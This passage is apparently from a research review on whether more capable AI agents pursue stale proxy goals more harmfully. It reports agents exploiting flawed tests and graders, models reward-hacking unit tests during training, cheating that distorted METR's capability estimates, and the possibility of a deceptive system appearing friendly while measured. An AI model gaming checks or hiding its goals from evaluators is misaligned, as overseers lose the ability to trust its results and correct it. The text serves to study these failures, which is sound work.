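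Those intervals match 2 and 38 exploits among 275 observations, the total that 40 six-step tasks and 35 longer chains would provide. But the paper also reports a rate above zero for V3 in all four kinds of task, which is impossible with only two exploits, so its finer breakdowns are doubtful. The difference between 2 and 38 is still far too large to be due to chance.

The two models are the same size, so size can't explain the difference. But Thaman did not train the models and calls the comparison observational. All of their training after the base model differed, so any part of it could be responsible.

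Thaman tested 13 models, none newer than 2025, and the table shows six of them. Success means a correct result, even if the agent got it through an exploit. The harder versions required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts.

| Model | Success | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
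| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Across all 13 models, success and exploit rates on the standard tasks have a correlation of only about 0.26. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate on these tasks and no exploits, while o3 was almost as successful but had many exploits.

Thaman also points out that within each company, the models given more reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited more. The Anthropic evidence is weak because the comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the difference could equally mean that later models cheat less.

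Every model used exploits more often on the harder versions, where honest solutions typically took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard versions. Restricting file access and checking each step more strictly lowered the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no change in success, so most exploits weren't necessary for a correct answer.

### Learning what the tests accept

Beigi and colleagues trained the models themselves, so they knew exactly what the training rewarded. They used reinforcement learning on programming problems, and the reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite with three known weaknesses. They measured the true score with a complete suite that played no part in the reward. A program counted as a *hack* if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed suite and less than 0.1 on the complete one.

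In the main run, a 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 after about 100 steps and then fell to 0.12, while the share of its programs that were hacks rose to about 65%. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they optimized policies against learned reward models.

The researchers wanted to know what the model learned before it began to hack. *Proxy reward internalization* is their term for the ability to judge whether a program is correct, predict whether the flawed tests will accept it, and explain how a wrong program could pass. They looked for each part of this ability in the model's written reasoning, answers to direct questions and internal activity. Their main score is the share of known hacks for which the model's answers clearly showed all three parts.

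The abilities appeared in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103, and frequent hacking began at about step 164. The score also helped to predict hacking. Among versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high scores hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with about 5% for those with low scores. Suppressing the related internal activity reduced the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, but more programs then failed both sets of tests.

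They repeated the training with models of different sizes.

| Parameters | Internalization score | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 0.65 |

The smallest model may have been unable to find the weaknesses, or may have needed more training than the fixed budget allowed. The increase in score from 7 to 14 billion parameters is less certain, because the smaller model's score of 0.62 is the one the paper gives for a version without instruction tuning, whereas the larger model's results match those of the tuned version in the main run. Instruction tuning raised the score by 0.12 at 7 billion parameters, so it may account for part of the increase. The paper lists a 32-billion-parameter model but gives no result for it in this comparison.

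The paper also does not give true scores by model size, so although larger models hacked more often, it is unclear whether they wrote fewer correct programs.

### Ability, training and search

Greater ability can make hacking either more or less common. Suppose an agent solves a fraction s of its tasks honestly and uses a shortcut on a fraction h of the rest. Its hacking rate is (1 − s)·h. A weak model with s = 0.1 and h = 0.1 hacks on 9% of tasks. A better model that has learned to find shortcuts, with s = 0.4 and h = 0.8, hacks on 48%. If s then rises to 0.9 and h stays the same, the rate drops to 8%, even though the model still uses shortcuts on 80% of the tasks it doesn't solve honestly.

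On this view, Beigi and colleagues' smallest model was too weak to cheat much, and stronger models did well on *SpecBench* because they could do more of the work. Thaman's results on harder tasks support part of this account, since exploits by the same models rose when honest work became harder. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) also reports that agents tend to hack more on harder tasks.

But the formula assumes that an agent cheats only when it can't solve the task, and that isn't true of the 14-billion-parameter model. Training on the flawed tests lowered its true pass rate from 0.49 to 0.12, so it learned to cheat on tasks it had been able to solve.

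But reinforcement learning isn't harmful in itself. When Beigi and colleagues took a model that hacked 40% of the time and continued training it with the complete tests, the rate fell to 6% within 20 steps. The algorithm was the same, so the reward made the difference. So R1-Zero's training may have rewarded exploits, or it may just have made the model more persistent in looking for a result that would pass. Thaman's comparison can't distinguish these explanations. Thaman also notes that the Claude 4.5 models, which had no exploits on standard tasks, were trained partly with reinforcement learning.

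Search can do harm even when the model's weights don't change, as it did with the Codex compiler. But a longer search may also find a better program, and the best search method on *SpecBench* differed between agents.

The three studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest, partly because they count different things. Most of the gap on *SpecBench* comes from features that don't work together, whereas Thaman counts rule-breaking even when the answer is correct. This reading doesn't fully account for Claude Code's large gaps. They might reflect incomplete work rather than cheating, but general ability as measured by MMLU doesn't explain them. None of the studies varied ability, training and search together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

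### When cheating distorts the measure of capability

Comparing stronger and weaker models also requires a measure of strength that cheating does not inflate. Cheating was a problem when METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

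| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This understates the ability of a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly, while counting cheating as success overstates it. Excluding attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

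METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged them and found none useful. Human judgement removes the automatic test that an agent could exploit, but the agent may still learn to impress the judges.

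*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures cheating on coding and other tasks. It gave nine agents assignments that clearly called for honest work but left a way to cheat. Averaged over ten kinds of task, cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 47% overall, but 0% on software engineering and 100% on tedious calculations. Phan and colleagues also report that earlier models cheat less even when they find an opportunity. This fits the worry that newer models are more prone to cheat, but they differ from earlier models in training as well as ability.

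A ranking from one benchmark may not hold on another. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* reports that four models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in one existing benchmark but on at most 2% in another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore warns against pooling cheating rates across benchmarks or using them to infer an effect of model size.

### Incomplete tests and stale proxies

*SpecBench* contains no distribution shift in the agent's task. The specification requires the features to work together from the start, but the visible tests don't check this. Claude's compiler faced something closer to a shift. Its developers had tested it only on valid programs, and it then accepted many invalid ones. But this happened to the compiler the agent had built, after the agent had stopped acting.

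Beigi and colleagues used a misspecified reward, since the flawed tests rewarded incorrect programs throughout training. When they later blocked two of the three weaknesses, the model switched to exploiting the one that was still rewarded. Blocking them did change the environment, but the model kept learning from the new reward, and its hacks had never correlated with the intended goal.

Thaman's and METR's tasks also had incomplete or poorly protected checks. Whether they exposed a stale proxy depends on how the companies trained the models. If the training checks were sound, a model that had learned to aim at passing them would have a stale proxy once it met a weak check, like the agent that learned to predict the engineer's verdict on code. If the training checks were weak, the developers had rewarded cheating directly. We can't determine which happened from the exploit rates alone.

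A direct test would train a model only on sound tests and then give it flawed ones. Beigi and colleagues did something similar when they trained a hacking model on the complete tests for 80 steps and then brought back the flawed ones. Its hacking rate was only 3% when the flawed tests returned, but it reached 25% after 22 steps of further training on them, compared with 164 steps the first time. This model had learned to hack before its training on the complete tests, so the result does not show what a model trained only on sound tests would do.

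## Whether stronger models fail consistently or erratically

A stronger agent can pursue an outdated goal more effectively only if it pursues that goal consistently. If its mistakes vary in direction from one attempt to the next, it isn't pursuing any goal through them, and the failure is one of capability. The claim that stronger agents fail worse when a proxy goes stale therefore depends on their failing consistently.

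Stronger models may fail erratically rather than consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in a blog post that smarter entities tend to behave less coherently, so a superhuman AI is unlikely to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, tested this "hot mess" theory on language models.

### Bias and variance

Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Its *bias* is the distance between its average answer and the correct one. Its *variance* is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. For squared errors,

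error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues add up the variance over a set of questions and divide it by the total error. They call the result "error-incoherence"; "erratic share" is a plainer name. Statisticians usually measure bias and variance across models trained on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead keep the same model and vary only the random sampling of its answers and, in some tests, the examples in its prompt.

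The table shows a worked example for one question with four options, where A is correct. Each answer is represented as a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so a wrong answer has a squared error of 2.

| Answers in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Erratic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 B, 10 C, 10 D | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
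| 15 A, 15 B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 15 A, 5 B, 5 C, 5 D | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 27 A, 3 B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The models in the first two rows are wrong equally often, but one always picks B and the other gives varying wrong answers. In the last row, all three mistakes are the same, but the erratic share is 90% because the model usually gets the question right. If a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability e and is otherwise right, its erratic share is 1 − e. A high share can therefore mean either that the wrong answers differ or that the model makes the same mistake only occasionally.

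The paper originally called its measure just "incoherence". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a post by LessWrong user RobertM, objected that readers would take this in its everyday sense. One of the paper's authors replied that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on several kinds of task:

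- multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU)
- 500 software problems from SWE-bench, where unit tests check the agent's code
- questions about a model's attitude to matters such as being disconnected, both with and without answer options.

They collected at least 30 samples per question. Most results use a version of the measure based on KL divergence, but the squared-error version in the table above gave similar trends.

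For all the main models and tasks, the erratic share of errors grew as the models reasoned longer about a question or took more actions on a coding task. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had a clearly higher erratic share. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one. The scatter would then come from the question, not the model. Long reasoning may also be a sign of confusion, as it may have been for DeepSeek R1.

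The researchers also varied the models' reasoning budgets. Larger budgets slightly lowered the erratic share for every model except Sonnet 4. So long reasoning is a sign of erratic errors, but the experiments don't show that it causes them.

Averaging several o4-mini answers on GPQA reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged, but bias stayed the same. An agent that has already deleted a file can't average over several attempts, so averaging works best for questions and for actions that can be undone.

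### Larger models

The results for model size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their remaining errors were more consistent on the easiest questions but more erratic on the hardest, although the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Results on GPQA were similar. The erratic share of errors on the hardest MMLU questions also rose with size in the Gemma 3 family, but not in the Llama 3 family.

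The arithmetic in the table may explain part of this pattern. On a hard question, a small model that guesses at random among four options has an erratic share of 50%. A larger model that is right half the time and spreads its other answers evenly over the wrong options has a share of 67%. On easy questions, a large model may get nearly everything right every time, so most of its remaining errors come from a few questions it always gets wrong. Both changes could happen without the model becoming more or less goal-directed.

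RobertM argues that the paper's abstract emphasised the wrong results, since in most experiments the erratic share of errors stayed the same or fell as models got larger. For Gemma 3 on MMLU, it fell in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the paper's three settings show a robust link between greater intelligence and more erratic errors. But one of these is his earlier survey, in which five people ranked 60 entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The other is an artificial task with very small networks. For the language models, RobertM's description fits the data better. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship "inconsistent".

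Other research also gives little sign that stronger agents behave more consistently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks and found only modest consistency in whether they succeeded. Newer frontier models were not reliably more consistent across its two benchmarks.

### Networks that imitate an optimizer

The artificial task is of interest here because it has an explicit target. The networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to imitate a simple program that moves a point in four dimensions towards the bottom of a bowl-shaped function,

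f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

The bottom of the bowl is at b, and the matrix A determines how steeply the sides rise in each direction. The program always moves downhill in steps of the same length. Hägele and colleagues used it to generate 20,000 paths, wrote the positions and steps as strings of digits, and trained the networks to predict each step from the current position. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

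Bias here is the distance from b to the average end point, and variance is the spread of the end points. As the networks grew, their total error fell, but bias fell much faster than variance. In made-up numbers, a small network might have a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, and a large one might have 1 and 1. Variance's share of the total error would rise from 20% to 50% while the total fell from 20 to 2.

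Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability. Sohl-Dickstein replies that he finds the distinction between ability and propensity confusing, but it is the same distinction as that between a capability failure and a misgeneralised goal. A small network that drifts to the wrong place and stalls there has a large bias, although nothing suggests it was aiming there. The fall in bias is therefore weak evidence about which goals networks learn.

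### Shares and amounts

The paper's abstract concludes that future AI systems may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In the blog post's hypothetical example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

Total harm can rise or fall as the erratic share of error grows. Suppose a company gives a model 100 tasks, and its error averages 0.2 per task, of which 30% is erratic (variance) and the rest is consistent (bias). The total error is 20, with 6 from variance and 14 from bias. A better model's error averages only 0.05 per task, of which 60% is erratic. On the same 100 tasks, its total is 5, with 3 from variance and 2 from bias. But if the company gives the better model 1,000 tasks, the total is 50, with 30 from variance and 20 from bias. Bias then adds more error than it did with the first model,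 even though it is a smaller share of the total.

RobertM asks why anyone should be reassured by a model whose variance is tiny but still a thousand times its bias. Sohl-Dickstein answers that this would be a much better position to be in, because any wrong goal the model pursued would differ between copies and over time. He also stresses that the paper separates the type of error from its frequency. His answer is reasonable for harms that require many consistent steps or many copies working towards the same end, but it is less reassuring when a single bad action is enough to cause harm.

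Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a similar pattern with a different measure, based on how far Qwen3 models disagreed with a larger one about the next word. Between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, both parts of the squared disagreement shrank, but the share due to its spread grew from 31% to 49%. The paper also shows why "less reliable" can mislead. On one set of long factual answers, the smallest model's rate of false claims started at 63.0% and rose by a relative 13.9% by the end of an answer, to about 72%. The largest model's rate started at 11.1% and rose by a relative 152.8%, to about 28%. The largest model therefore deteriorated more but was still far more accurate at the end.

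### Which wrong answer

Bias measures distance from the correct answer, not closeness to some rival goal. Suppose an agent pursues a stale target in one run out of ten, always skilfully and in the same way, and does the intended task in the other nine. Its erratic share is 90%, the same as that of the model in the last row of the table. Sohl-Dickstein says that an AI scheming against its developers would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome they don't want. This is true only if it acts on its goal in most of the measured runs. RobertM notes that a deceptive system could look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it.

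The coding results also don't show whether two failed runs failed in the same way. If an agent passes a unit test with probability p, the error on that test is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the erratic share of the error is p. Over many tests, the share is the chance that a second run would pass a test that the first run failed. Two runs that exploit the same loophole and two that contain unrelated bugs therefore look alike if they fail the same tests.

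Variation can also be part of a good strategy. A commenter on RobertM's post points out that the best way to play some games is to choose moves at random, so an excellent player would vary its moves from game to game. It would look erratic under a measure that compares those moves with a single correct answer.

Studies of which wrong answers models choose have found regularities. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The pairs agreed substantially more often, and more accurate models agreed more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, after adjusting for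 the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly.

These studies compare errors across different models, whereas Hägele and colleagues compare repeated answers from one model, so both results can be right. If two models each alternated between the correct answer and the same mistake, each would look erratic across repeated answers, but their errors would be highly similar to each other. A shared mistake might come from a shared shortcut, but it might also be a common misconception.

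Erratic errors can also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes an agent that loses track of important information, one that fails to look for it, and one that has it but weighs it wrongly. Only the last resembles a learned goal that has gone wrong. The post suggests repeating the relevant information just before the agent's decision to see whether the failure disappears, but it reports no results.

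### Tasks in which nothing has gone stale

These results are hard to apply to stale proxies, mainly because most of the tasks contain no change that would make a proxy diverge from the intended goal. In the red-door maze, for example, an agent that seeks red things has almost no bias until the doors change colour.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, which correspond to inner and outer alignment failures. They think the outer part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate in capable models trained on badly specified objectives. A stale proxy would add to the inner part.

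David Johnston's comment on the post makes the best case that the paper is still relevant. He argues that if a model's skills carried over to new situations better than its goals did, it would know how to reach its target and would have little reason to act at random. Its failures would then be consistent, like those of the CoinRun agent. Frequent erratic failures are therefore some evidence that skills don't carry over better than goals. The argument is sound, but the evidence has to come from situations where the intended and learned goals could lead to different behavior. Some trained maze agents do show coherent preferences in new environments.

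The artificial task could provide a direct test, though Hägele and colleagues don't report one. Suppose they moved the bottom of the bowl a distance D after training. The networks' only input is their current position, so they would keep heading for the old bottom. A stronger network that imitated perfectly would end there every time, with a squared bias of D² and no variance. If a weaker network's end points were spread evenly around the old bottom, it would have the same bias plus some variance. The stronger network would then fail completely consistently but have a smaller total error. For the stronger network to do worse, the weaker one's end points would have to lie closer to the new bottom on average, for example because it stalled on that side of the bowl.

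Before changing a language model's task, researchers could identify the answer that a stale proxy would favour, then count how many of the model's errors match it. The Redefine task already allows this, because a model that ignores the new value of π answers 3 when asked for π's first digit.

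## Retraining, rare counterexamples and learning after the change

The damage a stale proxy does depends on how long the agent keeps using it, as well as on the agent's skill. A model that gives 3 as the first digit of the redefined π, for example, is still using the old meaning because nothing has corrected it. Before deployment, developers can train an agent on cases where the proxy fails, or give it a new goal. After training ends, the agent has to notice the change itself or get help.

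### Levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* divides training levels into two kinds. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is best by the proxy is also best by the intended goal. If the cheese is in the corner of the maze, a mouse that takes the shortest route to the corner gets the full reward. In a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is best by the proxy is not best by the intended goal. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse can go straight to the corner and never eat.

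Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed mix and raises the average reward, so rare levels have little effect. Suppose the best possible return is 1 in every maze, and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in a thousand. One mouse always takes a perfect route to the corner and earns 0 when the cheese is elsewhere, so it averages 0.999. Another mouse always finds the cheese but wastes a few steps, and earns 0.99 in every maze. Ordinary training favours the first mouse because it gains more from better steering in the common mazes than it loses from pursuing the wrong goal in the rare ones. The second mouse has the higher average only if the cheese is away from the corner in more than 1% of mazes.

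The paper proves a general version of this. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels is ε or less, a policy that pursues only the proxy can meet that condition. Like the lemma of Friedl and colleagues, this result shows that training can end with the wrong goal, but not how often it does.

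### Training where the agent falls furthest short

In *minimax regret* training, a second program, the *adversary*, picks levels where the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible return) is high, and the agent trains on them. The adversary would give the first mouse only mazes with the cheese away from the corner, because the mouse's regret in those mazes is 1. The second mouse's regret is 0.01 in every maze, so this training favours the second mouse.

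In theory, this solves the problem. If an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels the adversary can choose. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole level and that the adversary finds the worst mix. If the adversary falls short of the worst mix, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

An adversary that picked the levels with the lowest returns would not work. When the researchers tried this with cheese in the corner, about 80% of the levels it kept were mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. An agent can't learn anything from these mazes, and because their regret is zero, an adversary that selects for high regret discards them.

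In practice, adversaries have to find high-regret levels by trial. Those in the experiments store 4,096 levels, regularly try new ones and keep those with the highest estimated regret. The simpler method draws new levels only from the ordinary training mix. The more advanced one also edits copies of stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments these edits never move the cheese, so they can produce many distinguishing mazes from an existing one but can't create one from an ordinary maze.

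The researchers tested three environments and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The table gives the approximate share at which each kind of training led agents to pursue the intended goal.

| Environment | Proxy | Ordinary training | Best minimax regret method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | Go to the corner | 10% | 0.001% |
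| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | 1% | 0.001% |
| Few keys, many chests | Collect keys | 10% | 0.001% |

At the smallest share, by a rough count from the training settings, the adversary would draw only about 16 distinguishing levels in a whole run of either cheese experiment, but copying them made up for their rarity.

The share of counterexamples that ordinary training needs varies. CoinRun agents needed only about 2%, and in the cheese-and-dish experiment the share depends on how conspicuous the dish is. The researchers gave the network six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to encourage it to learn the proxy. With one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust when counterexamples were a small share of the training data.

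### Where the adversary fails

The best method in the table calculates the highest possible return in each level exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. The practical alternative uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. This worked less well and failed badly in the keys and chests environment.

Suppose the best possible return in a maze with many keys and few chests is 2.9, but the agent wastes time on keys and gets 1.5. Its true regret is 1.4. If its best attempt so far earned 1.6, its estimated regret is only 0.1, so the adversary skips a maze the agent needs. The estimate stays low because the agent seldom does well by accident with so few chests. In this environment, ordinary training did better than the advanced adversary with estimated regret.

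The adversary also can't copy a distinguishing level that never appears. When the share of such levels was zero, the method succeeded only when the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests. The designers then don't have to know that the agent will mistake the corner for its goal, but they do have to let the position of the cheese vary.

Some agents still missed the cheese at certain positions. The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels, because otherwise the adversary may lead the agent to train on the error.

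These experiments did not compare stronger and weaker agents, but one of them varied training time. With the dish and a 0.1% share of counterexamples, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. At smaller shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did worse than most of the regret methods did in 200 million. Better optimisation therefore helps if the training contains enough counterexamples, because only counterexamples make the wrong goal earn slightly less reward than the right one.

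The paper's discussion of wider effects suggests that a more capable agent could do more harm with a wrong goal, but that a more capable adversary should be better at finding the rare levels that expose such a goal. The better results with more advanced adversaries give some support to the claim about adversaries. However, those adversaries had better editing tools and more accurate regret estimates, which is not the same as being a more capable learning system.

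### Old goals beneath new ones

Developers often train a system in several stages with different objectives. Brown and Young used small maze agents to test whether a later stage replaces what the system learned to pursue in an earlier one, and found that the old preferences often survive.

Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes. Twelve agents had one stage of training. Another 96 had a second stage of the same length, with a goal that was sometimes the same as the first. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 24 kinds of object, which gave 276 possible pairs. These objects included one colour and two shapes that had never been part of a goal. They tested each agent on each pair in 100 mazes.

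Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together. To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess rating, so that a larger lead meant a higher probability of being chosen. They fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the rest. This figure leaves out near-ties and comes from a larger set of nearly 300 agents, including some that had trained with unrewarded objects in the maze. It is good evidence that these agents' choices outside training were coherent.

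An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. Agents trained in two stages showed the same pattern on average. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left only a weak preference for the new feature. For example, an agent that has already learned to seek red things learns little about crosses from training on a red cross.

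Brown and Young explain this with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the network with ten hidden numbers, which determine how much the agent values each colour and shape. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its two features, and the agent goes for it, when it is the only object, with probability

e^v / (1 + e^v)

Each training stage raises the goal's value until it reaches a fixed target. In the version fitted to all the agents, the target is about 1.43, which corresponds to a probability of about 81%. In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another.

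A simplified version without those two effects reproduces the main findings. If all values start at 0 and the target is 1.4, training splits the required increase equally between the goal's two features.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

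In the second row, the second stage leaves the old values unchanged, and the agent ends up equally likely to choose the old goal or the new one. In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.7 when the second stage begins, so the agent needs to add only 0.35 to each feature.

The full model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last goal. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the two-stage agents better than the alternative models did. An alternative that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order matters less overall than the strongest individual examples suggest.

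According to the model's equations, training can also remove an old preference if the second stage includes the old goal as an object that earns nothing. An agent that chooses this object misses a chance of reward, so training lowers the object's value. A maze with this unrewarded object is a distinguishing level for the second stage. The findings about surviving preferences come only from agents trained without unrewarded objects, so they don't test this remedy.

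Brown and Young used one kind of network and one random seed for each training sequence, and did not vary capability. They add that much longer training might weaken the old preferences. In the model, extra training time makes no difference once the new goal has reached its target, because the agent then has no reason to change.

### A key that stops working

A language model's weights usually stay fixed after deployment, but software around it can record what it learns. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a list of rules about how its environment works, each in the form "under condition C, action A has result Y". After a surprising result, the system proposes a rule, which it must confirm in later episodes before acting on it. It narrows or removes the rule when it finds counterexamples.

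One test took place in a grid with two rooms, a locked door and three keys. The agent had 24 steps to lift a box in the far room. The red key matched the door but never worked. The blue key opened the door in the first 20 episodes and the green key in the next 20, and nobody told the agent about the switch. Two versions of the task each added another unexpected rule. In one, the agent had to shut the door and empty its hands before it could lift the box. In the other, the key only unlocked the door, and the agent then had to open it with empty hands.

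All three systems in the table used Claude Haiku 4.5. The frozen system relied on the language model's prior knowledge. WorldEvolver, an earlier system, updates a store of past observations and facts. The figures are the percentages of successful episodes before and after the switch.

| Task | Frozen | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| New key only | 48.3 → 50.0 | 20.0 → 26.7 | 83.3 → 78.3 |
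| Shut the door before lifting | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 61.7 → 95.0 |
| Open the door in two steps | 1.7 → 0 | 6.7 → 16.7 | 78.3 → 81.7 |

In one run of the door-shutting task, the rule about the blue key failed in episodes 21 and 22, and EvoBelief withdrew it. It succeeded again in episode 24, and an experiment in episode 26 confirmed the rule for the green key. On the two harder tasks together, EvoBelief succeeded in 79.2% of episodes, but in only 0.4% when it could not run experiments.

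The frozen system is a poor stand-in for an agent with an outdated belief. It never learned that the blue key worked, so its scores barely change at the switch. A better comparison would let a system learn the blue-key rule and then stop it from updating. That system might do worse than one that had never learned the rule, depending on how soon it gave up on the blue key and tried another.

The experiment also tests outdated beliefs rather than outdated goals. The agent's instructions were always to lift the box, and only the way to do it changed. An agent that is wrong about a key also sees evidence of its mistake, because the door stays shut. The CoinRun agent sees no such evidence as it heads for the right-hand wall, because everything it does works as well as it did in training.

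### Asking a mentor too late

If an agent can't correct its own goal, it might at least recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent had trained with the coin at the end of the level. It could ask for help from a mentor, a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. Each time it asked, the mentor chose the first agent's next move.

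The researchers first let the agent ask a better player to move for it when it was uncertain. They measured uncertainty in five ways, and with all of them the agent reached the coin more often than it did alone, as expected with a better player making some of the moves. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when it came to the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better.

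A program that detects unusual observations did better with the agent's internal activity as input than with the raw picture, but still only about as well as asking at random.

To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained controllers on the test levels to decide when the mentor should take over. A controller given the picture called the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A second controller, given only the agent's internal activity, called the mentor more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). This second controller had learned to call the mentor near ledges, where coins often lay.

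Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal activity probably doesn't represent the coin. Langosco and colleagues likewise found that the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. The conclusion isn't proven, because asking near ledges worked so well that the second controller had little need for information about the coin. If the conclusion is right, the agent can't notice that the coin has moved, however well it runs and jumps.

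The mentor's help also doesn't change the agent's goal. The agent doesn't learn from the mentor's moves, so without the mentor it would run past the coin again.

### When capability helps

After a change, an agent needs new information about the intended goal, and it has to learn from that information. Even if a CoinRun agent recognised that the coin was misplaced, it couldn't tell from its training whether its designers wanted the coin or the end of the level. It would need a reward, a correction or an instruction. The agent that followed the anti-expert received its past reward as an input, but it kept following as the penalties accumulated. Shah and colleagues' woodcutter recovered because it was still learning from the true reward and a few trees grew back. Retraining a reward model on fresh human choices provides a similar signal.

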